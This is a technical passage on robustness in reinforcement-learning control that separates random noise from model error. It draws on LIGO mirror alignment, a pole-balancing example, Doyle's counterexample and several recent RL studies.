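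where θ is the tilt and y is the distance between the beam and the mirror's axis of rotation. If the beam is 1 mm off the axis, a tilt of 10⁻¹⁶ radians changes the length by 10⁻¹⁹ metres. That is about as much as the loudest gravitational waves move a mirror.

The controller had to keep the typical error in the angle below 250 nanoradians and keep control noise between 10 and 30 Hz ten times below the limit set by quantum fluctuations in the light's pressure. It therefore had to act strongly at 2 Hz and hardly at all at 10 Hz. A linear filter with such a steep cutoff delays the correction, which can make the loop unstable. LIGO's engineers had improved their linear controller by hand for more than a decade without fully meeting the noise goal. Its stability margin was already thin, since doubling the loop's gain or delaying the correction by another 15 to 20 degrees of a cycle would have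 made the loop unstable.

### Which uncertainties are random and which are missing knowledge

The sensor noise comes from stray light, electronics and vibration of the sensor itself. It is aleatoric, as is the moment-to-moment shaking of the ground. The frequency of the unstable resonance is epistemic, because it has a definite value that more measurement would reveal. Buchli and colleagues give a formula for it:

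f = (1 / 2π) √((τ_p + τ_light) / I).

Here τ_p is the stiffness of the suspension, 9.72 newton-metres per radian, and I is the mirror's moment of inertia, 0.76 kg m². The stiffness from the light, τ_light, depends on the laser power and the curvature of the mirrors. At full power it is about 93 newton-metres per radian, so the light supplies roughly nine-tenths of the total stiffness and raises the resonance from 0.57 Hz to 1.86 Hz. A 10% drop in power would lower the resonance by about 5%. Each mirror also absorbs about a millionth of the light that reaches it, and the heat changes its roughly 2 km radius of curvature by up to 15 metres. If the radii of all the mirrors grew by that much, the resonance would fall by about 6%. The formula is useful for estimating how far the resonance can drift, but the measured resonance of 2.3 Hz is well above the calculated value.

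To measure the resonance precisely, engineers must either shake the mirrors hard enough to overpower the other noise or record for a long time. Shaking them too hard can put the detector out of operation for 30 to 90 minutes. Long measurements should wait until the mirrors reach a steady temperature, which takes a few hours, and engineers cannot make them during astronomical observation.

Like the noise of unknown variance discussed earlier, the strength of the ground motion is a borderline case, because engineers can measure it on a particular day.

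### How training represents each uncertainty

Buchli and colleagues trained the policy in a linear simulator fitted to measurements of the Livingston detector in Louisiana. Two Gaussian noise processes drive the simulator, one for ground motion and one for the sensor, and the strength of each varies with frequency. To separate them, the researchers attributed all recorded noise below about 8 Hz to outside disturbances and all noise above that to the sensor.

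The noise varies throughout each episode of 1,024 simulated seconds. Two parameters change only between episodes, as in the domain randomisation described earlier. The program draws a resonance frequency between 0.8 and 1.2 times the measured value and multiplies the ground motion by a random factor between 1 and 5. By the formula, laser power alone would have to fall by about 40% to lower the resonance by 20%, so the range looks more than wide enough for ordinary drift.

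The paper's supplement classifies parameter variation as a source of epistemic uncertainty, random noise as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, and the multiplier on ground motion as a source of both. It lists no variation in the strength of the sensor noise, either in training or in the later simulated tests. The policy therefore learned to handle one level of sensor noise, and the tests did not show how it would respond to a noisier sensor.

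### One second of past readings

A single angle reading is not enough, so the best-performing policy receives the last 256 readings of the angle error, along with its own past actions. At 256 readings per second, this history covers one second, which is ten cycles of a 10 Hz vibration and about two cycles of the unstable resonance. An earlier version used 128 readings.

The policy network processes this history with eight layers of dilated convolutions, which combine inputs at set spacings. The first layer combines neighbouring readings, the second combines results two steps apart, the third four steps apart, and so on up to 128. Together they cover all 256 readings without an enormous number of weights. Buchli and colleagues found the necessary history length by trial. They believe the policy needs so long a history mainly to separate slow motion from fast noise, not because the physical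 noise is correlated over long periods.

The policy deliberately carries no other memory from step to step, because a network with long-term memory could learn peculiarities of the simulator that the real detector does not share. The critic does have such memory, but it is used only during training. Without long-term memory, and with its weights fixed on the instrument, the policy can adjust to the current resonance only as far as the last second of data reveals it. It cannot gradually identify the resonance over several minutes, as the online methods in the previous section might.

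### Rewards for each band of frequencies

A simple penalty on the angle error, like the −x² used for the pole, would not distinguish noise at 15 Hz from noise at 1 Hz, which is much less harmful. Buchli and colleagues instead pass the simulated signals through filters that each select a band of frequencies. One filter selects angle errors below about 3 Hz, and the other three select the controller's action from 8 to 20 Hz, from 20 to 30 Hz, and above 30 Hz. In the measurement band, they score the action rather than the angle error because the tilt it causes is too small for the angle sensor to detect.

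Each filter's output v becomes a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k)),

where k falls in a straight line from ln 19 at a "good" level of v to −ln 19 at a "bad" level. The score is therefore 0.95 at the good level and 0.05 at the bad one. For the filter from 8 to 20 Hz, those levels are 0.1 and 2.5 counts, the arbitrary units of LIGO's control system.

The reward at each step is the product of the scores, so a policy cannot make up for a badly aligned mirror by being very quiet, or for noise by aligning the mirror well. If three scores are 0.95 and the fourth is 0.05, their average is 0.73 but their product is only 0.04. The levels for the angle error scale with the ground-motion multiplier, so an episode with strong shaking does not score poorly merely because the task was harder.

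### Tests in simulation

Before using a policy on the detector, Buchli and colleagues tested it in simulation under a wider range of conditions than in training.

| Condition | In training | In the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of ground motion | 1 to 5 times | 1 to 10 times |
| Unstable resonance | Within 20% | Within 20% |
| Other resonances | Fixed | Within 20% |
| Sudden steps and impulses | None | Up to 100 counts |
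| Short bursts of oscillation | None | 3 to 30 Hz, up to 100 counts |
| Extra delay | None | Up to 50 control steps |

The bursts imitate glitches recorded on the real detector. Shifting the other resonances tested the policy on unfamiliar dynamics, but the unstable resonance, which is the main epistemic uncertainty, stayed within its training range.

The supplement lists these scenarios but gives no pass rates or failure points for the policy. The longest delay, 50 steps, is about 0.2 seconds, or nearly half a cycle of the unstable resonance. A correction that late would push in nearly the opposite direction from the one needed, so the policy probably could not withstand the whole range.

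The supplement shows only one response, to a burst near the unstable resonance. The policy reacted mildly, partly because the network's design caps its output. A linear controller computed by convex optimisation reacted much more violently. Andric, one of the paper's authors, adds in *Deep Loop Shaping* (2025), slides for a meeting on the planned Einstein Telescope, that the policy took longer to settle and left a slow oscillation afterwards. Andric considers this acceptable as long as the mirror stays within bounds, because noise between 10 and 30 Hz matters more.

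The team also tried the method on a smaller set of mirrors at Caltech's 40-metre prototype. Andric lists physical tests that a controller survived, apparently at the prototype, including switching the sensors off and on and banging on the vacuum chamber.

### Results on the detector

The policy then took sole control of common hard pitch at Livingston. The table compares two of the policy's runs with measurements of the standard linear controller taken just before each run. Angle errors are converted from counts to nanoradians using the supplement's factor of 2.5 nanoradians per count.

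| | August 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Past readings used by the policy | 128 | 256 |
| Length of run | 55 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Control noise at 10–30 Hz, linear controller | 0.68 counts | 0.79 counts |
| Control noise at 10–30 Hz, policy | 0.16 counts | 0.025 counts |
| Angle error, linear controller | 28 nanoradians | 28 nanoradians |
| Angle error, policy | 84 nanoradians | 83 nanoradians |

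In December the policy cut control noise in the band about 32-fold, and up to 100-fold at some frequencies, which met the design goal. Total time on the detector, including a run in April 2024, was well over an hour, but 55 minutes of that came from a different policy that cut the noise only about fourfold.

The angle error roughly tripled under both policies but stayed at a third of the 250-nanoradian limit. Some increase is expected, as with a low gain on the pole, but part of it may come from inaccuracies in the simulator. Buchli told Physics World that the controllers worked as well on hardware as in simulation. The recorded signals match the simulated ones closely above 0.1 Hz but diverge from them below it. The simulator leaves out the upper pendulum stages, which take over the slowest corrections, and randomising the resonance does not add them.

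These runs are much better evidence of feature robustness than of epistemic robustness. Nearly everything a controller does between 10 and 30 Hz is a response to sensor noise, so control noise in that band is a fairly direct measure of how much sensor noise gets through. The resonance, however, drifts over hours as the mirrors warm, and nobody deliberately shifted it during a run. The policy stayed stable on three different days, which is encouraging, but Buchli and colleagues do not report how far the resonance was from its modelled value on any of them. They also do not compare the policy with one trained at a fixed resonance, so it is unknown how much the randomisation contributed.

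The work has not yet produced a gain for astronomy either. Andric's list of future work includes controlling the three other hard modes, demonstrating better sensitivity, and operating reliably in high-noise conditions.

### Robustness without a guarantee

Buchli and colleagues state that they have no theoretical predictor of the policy's robustness, unlike designers who use traditional robust control. They optimised their own linear controllers under a constraint that guarantees stability if the unstable resonance moves by up to 20% either way. They trained the policy over the same range, but training on many sampled systems does not prove stability on the systems between them. The researchers still judged the linear controllers unfit for the observatory, because the controllers were themselves unstable and reacted too aggressively to disturbances.

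A later method may combine low noise with an explicit stability margin. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) note that controllers optimised only for noise are barely stable, so a small change in the detector can destabilise them. The pole's best gain for a noisy sensor had the same weakness. Their method searches for the linear controller with the lowest noise that keeps a chosen stability margin. They applied it to a different mirror motion, so its results are not directly comparable with the policy's. Each controller is also optimal only for the noise model used to compute it.

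The noise model is a weakness of the learned policy too. The simulated noise is Gaussian, but real ground motion and sound also cause sudden, large disturbances, which are far too rare in a Gaussian model. The tests with the simulated glitches covered some of these disturbances before deployment, but the policy did not train on them.

On the detector, the policy's output was also less steady over time than the linear controller's, with weak transients above about 5 Hz. Transients can cause false alarms in LIGO's search for signals, which works best when the background noise is steady and Gaussian. Buchli and colleagues judge that the large reduction in noise currently outweighs this drawback, but they expect that the transients could start to matter if the detector's sensitivity approaches its quantum limit.

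## Does one kind of robustness bring the other?

The mirror controller was trained with sensor noise and a varying resonance at the same time, so its results do not show whether either would have been enough alone. If noise alone were enough, designers could skip the harder job of working out how the real system might differ from the simulator. The argument that noise is enough is that it pushes a policy into unusual states during training, so the policy learns to recover from them. In this argument, a changed system behaves like the old one with extra disturbances, so a policy that has learned to recover from disturbances should also cope with a changed system.

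The first two steps hold for the pole, but the conclusion does not follow. Sensor noise keeps the pole moving around its target, and a pole with a = 1.3 behaves like the old one with an extra push of 0.2 times the lean. However, this push always points away from the target and grows with the lean, so it can make a stable loop unstable, which noise cannot do.

Noise can still help or harm by changing which gain is best. Engineers call random pushes on the state, such as gusts, process noise. If the sensor noise has variance s and the process noise has variance q, the long-run variance of the lean is

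Var(x) = (s k² + q) / (1 − (a − k)²).

The table gives the gain that minimises this variance at a = 1.1, and the value of a at which a policy with that gain lets the pole fall.

| Sensor noise variance | Process noise variance | Best gain | Pole falls at a = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 2.10 |

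Process noise raises the best gain, and a larger value of a happens to require a higher gain too. Process noise of variance 0.35 would even make the best gain 0.531, the worst-case gain for a up to 1.3, but a designer would already have to know that range to choose 0.35. Sensor noise lowers the best gain. On the pole, then, increasing either kind of robustness reduces the other.

### An optimal controller with almost no margin

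Process noise does not help every linear system. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle published a two-variable system whose best controller for Gaussian noise is on the verge of instability:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w,

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w,

y = x₁ + v.

Here w is process noise and v is sensor noise. The sensor reports only x₁, so the controller has to infer x₂. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, use a version with time steps of 0.1 seconds. Written as x_next = A x + B u + B_w w and y = C x + v, it has the matrices

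A = [1.1052, 0.1105; 0, 1.1052], B = [0.0053; 0.1052], B_w = [0.1105; 0.1052], C = [1, 0],

where semicolons separate the rows. The process noise has variance 1,000 and the sensor noise has variance 1. The cost at each step is 1,000 (x₁ + x₂)² + u², so deviations are expensive and pushes are cheap.

The optimal controller estimates both variables with a Kalman filter and applies a force to counter the estimated values. According to Venkataraman and Seiler, the loop becomes unstable if that force is consistently 0.07% stronger or 2% weaker than the model assumes, a tolerance too tight for any real motor.

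The reason is easiest to see in the original equations. The filter corrects each estimate by d times the gap between the actual and the expected reading, and the controller's push is −f times the sum of the two estimates. Suppose a real push has m times the effect that the filter assumes. The equations for the state and its estimate then combine into a polynomial of degree four, whose roots are the growth rates of the closed loop. Its constant term is

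1 + (1 − m) d f,

and the loop can be stable only if this is positive, which requires m < 1 + 1/(d f). With the costs and noise above, d and f are both about 33.7, so a push that is 0.09% too strong already breaks the condition. To infer x₂, the filter has to account for the controller's own pushes, and the two large gains multiply any error in that account. More process noise increases d, and a heavier penalty on the state increases f, so the margin can become as small as one likes.

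Process noise had the opposite effect on the pole. The pole's sensor gives a noisy measurement of the whole state, and the pole's best policy needs no filter with a memory of past pushes. Theory guarantees good margins for controllers that receive the exact full state, but Doyle's example shows that there is no such guarantee when a controller has to estimate part of the state from noisy readings.

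Venkataraman and Seiler then looked for a controller by trial and error. Their policies had four adjustable numbers and no access to the matrices. A program started from 30,000 random settings and took 100 steps from each towards higher reward, which it calculated exactly to save time. The best policy performed 8.3% worse than the optimum and became unstable if its pushes were 1.1% too strong or 3.7% too weak. The optimum has an even smaller margin, so a better learner would have found a more fragile policy.

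To fix this, they multiplied the policy's action by 1 + δ during training, with δ drawn uniformly between −b and b for each collection of data. As they raised b from 0 to 0.4, the margin widened and the cost rose. The method also worked on a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, where the optimal controller tolerated combined changes in gain and timing of only about 0.9%. The method is domain randomisation of one parameter, the strength of the actuator, rather than added noise.

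The same remedy helps little with the pole. If the program draws a factor between 0.6 and 1.4 for each run and multiplies every push in that run by it, the best gain rises only from 0.191 to about 0.217, because a gain of 0.191 already tolerates pushes at 53% of their modelled strength. If the program draws a new factor at every step, the best gain stays at exactly 0.191.

### Policies that act at random

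The strongest theoretical support for a link concerns randomness in the policy's own actions. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that the maximum-entropy bonus for varied actions also protects against some changes in the dynamics. Let r be the reward that the designer cares about, which must be positive, and T the number of steps. The policy trains on a more pessimistic reward,

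(1/T) log r + entropy of the next state.

Its training score then gives a lower bound on the return, including the bonus, that it would earn with reward r under the worst dynamics in a certain set. For policies that choose from a list of actions, this set is larger when the policy acts more randomly.

The guarantee applies to r, not to the reward used in training, which weakens it considerably. If the dynamics are equally random everywhere, the entropy of the next state is constant and the designer can ignore it. For the pole to train on its usual reward of −x², r must then be e^(−x²), up to a scale factor. This r is 0.0001 at a lean of 3 and practically zero at a lean of 100, so the guaranteed return is almost the same for a wobbling pole and a fallen one. The set of dynamics is also unusual, and Eysenbach and Levine warn that the policies may not be robust over the sets that other robust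 methods use.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In one, a simulated arm learned to insert a peg in a hole, and a search program then moved the hole to the hardest position within a set distance. With small displacements, policies trained with and without the entropy bonus both succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the bonus still worked, and beyond that neither did. In another task, the arm pushed a puck to a goal, and the researchers knocked the puck aside after 20 steps. Only the policy trained with the largest bonus coped with the bigger knocks. When they changed the masses of simulated robots, policies trained with a large bonus did at least as well as those trained with two methods designed for robustness.

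The policies trained with the bonus succeeded for a different reason than the original argument gives. They had learned many routes to the goal, and some still worked after the change, whereas the policy trained without the bonus always took the same route. Learning many routes should help when there is a new obstacle or the target has moved, but it would not help with balancing the pole, because there is only one way to keep it up.

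Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues found that a moderate entropy bonus also made policies less sensitive to noisy readings, so maximum-entropy training may bring both kinds of robustness. But they phased the bonus out early in training, whereas the policies in the peg and puck tasks take many routes because they still act randomly when in use. The two findings may therefore have different causes.

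### Bad luck and a wrong model

A policy that guards against bad luck also guards against certain errors in the model. Suppose a policy on a known system has ten equally likely runs, of which nine return 100 and one returns 0. Its average return over the worst fifth of runs is 50. An adversary who can make any run up to five times as likely would raise the probability of the bad run from 0.1 to 0.5, which also gives an average return of 50.

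The average return over the worst fraction ε of runs equals the expected return under the worst model in which no run is more than 1/ε times as likely as before, so training for one is the same as training for the other. Chow and co-authors showed this for Markov decision processes in 2015. EPOpt takes its worst fraction over possible systems, whereas here the policy trains on one system and the worst runs are those with unlucky noise.

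The equivalence covers a wrong parameter only for a short time. In one example, a pole has process noise of variance 1 and a gain of 0.70. If a is really 1.3, the extra pushes could still be gusts under the model with a = 1.1, but the gusts would have to keep blowing away from the target. After about 35 steps, a typical sequence of movements is more than five times as likely under a = 1.3 as under a = 1.1. It then lies outside the set that training on the unluckiest fifth protects against, and moves further outside with each step. A changed system resembles a run of disturbances, as the original argument assumes, but noise becomes less likely to produce that run as it gets longer.

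### Flat reward surfaces

Both kinds of robustness might come from a single property of a policy, that its return stays high when its weights change. Petzka and colleagues linked a flat loss to feature robustness in supervised learning, and Lee and Yoon (2025) apply a similar idea to control in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They train with PPO, but each update first finds the small weight change that would lower the return most, then improves the policy from that worse point. This favours policies with that property.

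Lee and Yoon prove a link between this flatness and errors in the action. If the return stays at its maximum for every weight change up to size E, it also stays there for action errors up to some size Δ, where Δ is at most roughly E times the sensitivity of the action to the weights. The result gives no minimum for Δ, so on its own it guarantees little. For changed dynamics, they offer only an informal argument.

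In their experiments, they trained five copies of each policy on an unchanged simulator and tested each copy 100 times under each condition. The table shows the change in return on the two-legged Walker2d. The table includes robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which trains a policy against an adversary that disturbs the environment.

| Change in the test | Ordinary PPO | RARL | PPO with flat reward |
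|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to actions | −88% | −81% | −60% |
| Torso 20% heavier | −84% | −1% | +2% |
| Friction 12% lower | −5% | −36% | +1% |

The flat policy did best in every row, which supports the idea of a common cause. The RARL policy is evidence against a general link, because a heavier torso barely affected it but noisy actions cut its return by four-fifths. Tolerance of one model error also does not guarantee tolerance of another. Ordinary PPO failed with the heavier torso but tolerated low friction, while RARL did the reverse. Lee and Yoon did not test noisy readings, so the link from flatness to feature robustness in control still rests on theory from supervised learning.

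### A drug-dosing policy and a wrong mutation rate

Random events in training seem to prepare a policy for more events of the same kind. Engelhardt (2019), in *Dynamic Control of Stochastic Evolution*, trained policies to dose simulated bacteria that can mutate and become resistant. Every four hours, for up to seven days, the policy received a count of each cell type, of which there were up to four, and chose a dose. A treatment succeeded if it killed all the bacteria within the seven days. Mutations were possible in only 30% of the training episodes, and in those episodes each cell division had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a mutant.

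Engelhardt then raised the mutation probability, running 200 simulations with mutations at each level. The one-drug policy succeeded every time, even when one division in ten produced a mutant, 100,000 times the training rate. The two-drug policy succeeded every time at rates up to one in a thousand, but only 47% of the time at one in a hundred.

Engelhardt writes that the randomness in training "may have contributed" to this, but trained no policy without it for comparison. Feedback alone could explain much of the result. The policy observes each resistant population when it appears and raises the dose until that population is gone, so it does not need information about how often mutants arise. In the single-drug tests, the total dose rose with the mutation rate while the length of treatment hardly changed.

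A wrong mutation rate is also a fairly easy test of the policy. Like the variance of noise, the rate only describes how random events behave on average. At a higher rate, the policy more often faces situations it met in training. A new cell type that responded differently to the drugs would be a harder test. To prepare the policy for that, Engelhardt suggests varying the resistance levels in training, which would be domain randomisation.

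### A wrong parameter or a wrong input

The most direct evidence comes from studies that measure both kinds of robustness on the same policies. *HypEMBER* (Botteghi, Fasel and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on systems with adjustable parameters, which the policy receives as input alongside its sensor readings. HypeRL uses one network to generate the policy's weights from these inputs. SUNRISE uses an ensemble of five policies and five critics. HypEMBER combines the two methods.

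All the policies were trained on exact inputs. One task was to stabilize the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which models flame fronts, and the other was to steer a particle to a target in a swirling flow. In the flame task, the errors had a standard deviation of 20% of the signal for the readings and 30% for the parameter. In the particle task, both were 40%. The table shows total rewards from single runs, where values closer to zero are better.

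| Task | Error | HypEMBER | SUNRISE | HypeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | None | −53.6 | −59.4 | −52.6 |
| Flame | Readings | −67.1 | −70.8 | −68.1 |
| Flame | Parameter | −61.1 | −73.7 | −66.7 |
| Flame | Both | −76.7 | −84.7 | −89.1 |
| Particle | None | −9.8 | −8.8 | −44.7 |
| Particle | Readings | −315.9 | −629.8 | −376.6 |
| Particle | Parameter | −9.1 | −8.3 | −155.2 |
| Particle | Both | −307.8 | −631.4 | −368.1 |

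The methods rank differently on the two kinds of robustness. In the flame task, SUNRISE lost the fewest points to noisy readings (11.4) and the most to a wrong parameter (14.3). In the particle task, the wrong parameter had little effect on it, but it did worst with noisy readings. Each row of the table compares runs from a single starting point, so the exact order means little. Over many runs, the two ensemble methods were the most robust to high levels of error.

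However, the "wrong parameter" was probably wrong only in the policy's input. Botteghi and colleagues define the error as a perturbation of the parameter that governs the dynamics, but they also describe it as misspecified knowledge of that parameter, and within each task they used the same model parameter for all the runs in the table. Errors in the parameter also barely affected a short polynomial policy that had learned to give the parameter almost no weight. Ignoring the input would have given little protection if the system itself had changed.

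If that reading is right, both tests concern errors in the inputs. For a policy that relies on the parameter, a wrong value has the same effect as a wrong model. A pole controller that receives a value for a and sets its gain to a − 1/a will let the pole fall if it receives 1.1 when the true value is 1.3. But a policy can pass such a test by ignoring the parameter. A controller with a fixed gain of 0.531 would pass, but the pole would still fall at a = 1.6.

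HypEMBER also has an optional rule for choosing actions, which subtracts a fraction of the critics' disagreement from their average estimate. This disagreement is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty. In the flame task, the rule helped with noisy readings but not with a wrong parameter.

### Noise and body mass on the same robots

Overlapping research teams tested two methods by actually changing the system. You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, add a reward for actions that a second network can predict from the previous action and from the states before and after. The idea is that a policy with a simple, regular gait responds to fewer irrelevant details. They trained 20 copies of each policy on six simulated walking, running and standing tasks, then changed the body mass or added noise. The table shows the percentage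 of the original reward that each method kept.

| Change in the test | Trajectory entropy | RPC | LZ-SAC | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the body mass | 75.5 | 73.7 | 66.0 | 69.7 |
| 1.5 times the body mass | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
| Strongest noise in readings | 78.8 | 79.9 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
| Strongest noise in actions | 90.1 | 90.7 | 68.4 | 89.1 |

The trajectory-entropy method builds on soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. RPC limits how much information the policy takes from the state, and LZ-SAC rewards sequences of actions that compress well.

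Trajectory entropy improved on soft actor-critic in every row, keeping about 6 or 7 points more when the mass changed but only about 1 point more with the strongest noise. The difference between the two properties is clearer with LZ-SAC, which kept 5 points more than soft actor-critic with a heavier body but 21 points less with noisy actions.

A weak policy can look robust when its losses are given as percentages, as with the pole controller that ignores its sensor. LZ-SAC averaged a score of 1 on the humanoid walking task, compared with 317 for soft actor-critic, so it had almost no score to lose. The comparison between trajectory entropy and soft actor-critic is more reliable, because trajectory entropy also scored higher on all six tasks before any change.

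*Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that rewards regularity in both states and actions across the whole run. Total correlation measures how much shorter a description of the run is when it covers all the steps together instead of one at a time. With noisy readings, noisy actions or small changes in mass, the method earned more reward than its competitors on average over eight tasks. On the task of making a two-legged cheetah run, though, it beat soft actor-critic when the actions were noisy or the mass changed, but not when the readings were noisy.

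Neither method adds noise to the readings during training, so these results do not show that training with noise prepares a policy for a changed system. They suggest that a regular gait helps with both problems, usually more with one than the other. The benefit may be limited to tasks like walking. The total-correlation method deliberately pushes policies towards open-loop behaviour, in which actions depend less on the readings. A well-chosen gait can tolerate that, but balancing a pole requires feedback.

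### Which noise prepares a policy for which error

Noise in training prepares a policy for a model error if both require the same change in the policy. On the pole, sensor noise requires a lower gain, which makes the policy less robust to a larger a but more robust to other errors. The table shows how much stronger or weaker the motor can be than the model assumes, and how many steps late the policy can receive each reading, before the pole falls at a = 1.1.

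| Noise in training | Best gain | Motor strength tolerated, relative to the model | Longest delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise only | 0.191 | 0.52 to 11 times | 6 steps |
| Sensor and process noise, both of variance 1 | 0.703 | 0.14 to 3.0 times | 1 step |
| Process noise only | 1.1 | 0.09 to 1.9 times | None |

Designing a policy for sensor noise therefore also helps it tolerate errors that make the feedback too strong or too late. Designing it for process noise helps it tolerate errors that make the feedback too weak, such as a weak motor or a lean that grows faster than expected. Noise added to the actions has the same effect as process noise here, because both push the pole directly. A designer who expects a heavier payload cannot rely on designing for sensor noise, although that may help with a slow communication link.

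Even this rule needs checking on each system. In Doyle's example, more process noise leaves the controller unable to tolerate a push that is even slightly too strong. Choosing a random value for the uncertain parameter and holding it for a whole run is safer than adding noise, because its benefit does not depend on two different problems happening to need the same gain.

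## Estimating the two uncertainties separately, and the cost of confusing them

In the pole example, a noisier sensor calls for a lower gain, while a larger value of a calls for a higher one. A controller that detects only that its predictions have become worse does not have enough information to choose between these adjustments. It needs separate estimates of random noise and missing knowledge, which can be used during training to decide which value estimates to trust, or during operation to choose a response. Several methods produce both estimates, but these do not always measure the quantities they are named after.

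### Learning the size of the noise

A network can learn the noise variance if it has two outputs, a prediction μ and a variance s. Training minimises

loss = (y − μ)² / (2s) + ½ log s,

where y is the value that actually occurs. A large s makes errors cheap but raises the second term. Averaging over the data and setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = average of (y − μ)².

The second output therefore learns the average squared error of the first. It can vary with the input, so the network can learn that a distance sensor is noisier in rain.

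This average equals the noise variance only if μ is correct. If μ is off by b, s becomes the noise variance plus b². For example, if the noise variance is 0.09 and μ is off by 0.3, s is 0.18, so half of the apparent noise is model error.

### Disagreement between models

An ensemble whose members each predict a mean and a variance can estimate both uncertainties through the law of total variance. The variance of the members' means is the epistemic part. *EUBRL* (2025) applies the same idea to a belief over the dynamics. It measures how much the average next state varies across the dynamics the belief allows, does the same for the reward, and combines the two.

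An estimate of epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. *SEVI* (2026) describes a test of this on a real robot that plugs in a USB connector. The robot's evidential critic is a network that predicts the risk of breaking a safety constraint and outputs the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction. The researchers trained it on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 runs from a region where insertion fails, then compared the versions on the same 50 new runs. Epistemic uncertainty fell each time they added data. When they used the critic to block actions, predicted risk flagged actions likely to break a constraint, while epistemic uncertainty flagged actions for which there was too little data to judge the risk. The test with more data confirms that the uncertainty estimate responds to missing knowledge, but checking that it responds to nothing else would require another test with added noise.

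### A distribution of returns

The quantity that matters for a controller is usually the return. Özalp lists three sources of randomness in the targets a critic learns from: the rewards, the dynamics and the policy's own random actions. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Robaglia and colleagues, 2019) presented an early method for separating this randomness from missing knowledge. Its network estimates several quantiles of the return, such as the values the return stays below in 25%, 50% and 75% of runs. Widely spaced quantiles mean that the return is very random.

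To measure missing knowledge, they use a posterior over the network's weights, which is a probability distribution over the weights that the data leave plausible. If the estimated quantiles change a lot between plausible sets of weights, the network has not seen enough data. The two parts are

epistemic = average over quantiles of the variance between sets of weights,

aleatoric = variance over quantiles of the mean across sets of weights,

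and they add up to the total variance.

Estimating these quantities accurately takes many sets of weights, but two networks, A and B, give a usable approximation. The epistemic part is half the average squared difference between their quantiles, and the aleatoric part is the covariance of A's quantiles with B's. Suppose A estimates the three quantiles as 80, 100 and 120, and B estimates them as 90, 110 and 130. The networks differ by 10 at every quantile, so the epistemic part is 10² / 2, or 50. Both put the outer quantiles 20 away from the middle one, so the aleatoric part is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3, or about 267. If an error raised all six estimates by 50, neither result would change, so the method cannot detect an error that the networks share.

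Clements and colleagues tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart, training with the cart starting at the centre of its track and testing from other positions. Only the policy that used the epistemic estimate to guide exploration both learned the original task almost perfectly and performed well from the new positions. On four Atari games, however, using both estimates gave no advantage over a standard method that learns quantiles without separating the uncertainties.

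They also tracked the estimate of epistemic uncertainty through one game of Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The estimate rose sharply when a display fault hid the ball behind some bricks. The fault was in the readings, but it raised the estimate of missing knowledge, presumably because such images were rare in training.

### How noise can trap an agent that seeks novelty

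Some agents receive an extra reward for exploring, often equal to the error of their own predictions. The idea is that a large error marks something the agent has not yet learned. But the average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = noise variance + squared model error.

Learning reduces only the second part. Suppose an unexplored corridor has an initial squared model error of 4, while a television showing static has a noise variance of 1. The corridor gives the agent more reward until learning brings the model error there below 1. After that, the television gives more reward indefinitely, and the agent stays in front of it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

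Rewarding an agent for disagreement within an ensemble helps keep it from being drawn to random noise such as TV static, because with enough data all the members predict the same average for the static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) proposes rewarding learning progress instead. A second network estimates what the prediction error was before the latest update, and the reward is that estimate minus the current error. Static brings no learning progress, so the agent gets almost no reward for watching it.

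They compared these rewards on a simulated car in a valley, counting the share of 100 regions of the state space that each agent visited. In a second version, one of the actions froze the car and replaced the reading with random numbers. With this action available, coverage fell from 91% to 13% for a method based on prediction error, from 91% to 61% for ensemble disagreement, and from 77% to 67% for learning progress. The results under noise varied too much over five runs to rank the last two with confidence. Noise can also cause ensemble disagreement at first, because with few data each member fits a different sample of the noise.

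### Holding buses at stops

The same confusion can damage training when uncertainty is penalized instead of rewarded. In *RE-SAC*, Zhang and Zheng (2026) studied a policy that decides how long to hold a bus at each stop. A late bus has more passengers to pick up, which delays it further, until the next bus catches up. Holding some buses briefly keeps them evenly spaced. The simulated route had 22 stops, with random passenger arrivals and traffic speeds.

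RE-SAC extends soft actor-critic with a separate treatment for each uncertainty. For missing knowledge, it trains several critics, ten by default, and lowers the value estimate where they disagree. Leaving out the bonus for varied actions, each critic learns the target

r + γ × (mean of the critics − λ × variance of the critics),

where λ sets the size of the penalty.

To handle random traffic, RE-SAC penalises large weights in the critics. If noise moves the next state by an average distance of at most δ, and the value function has Lipschitz constant L, the expected value can fall by at most δL. Smaller weights lower the upper bound on L, so the value estimate is less sensitive to noise in the bus's next state.

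| Version | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Both penalties | About −0.4 million |
| Ordinary soft actor-critic | About −0.55 million |
| Weight penalty only | About −0.55 million |
| Disagreement penalty only | About −1.2 million |

Zhang and Zheng attribute the collapse in the last row to confusing the two uncertainties. Random traffic made the critics disagree even about familiar situations, and the penalty treated this disagreement as a lack of data. The value estimates fell below −3,000, and the policy stopped using actions that worked well.

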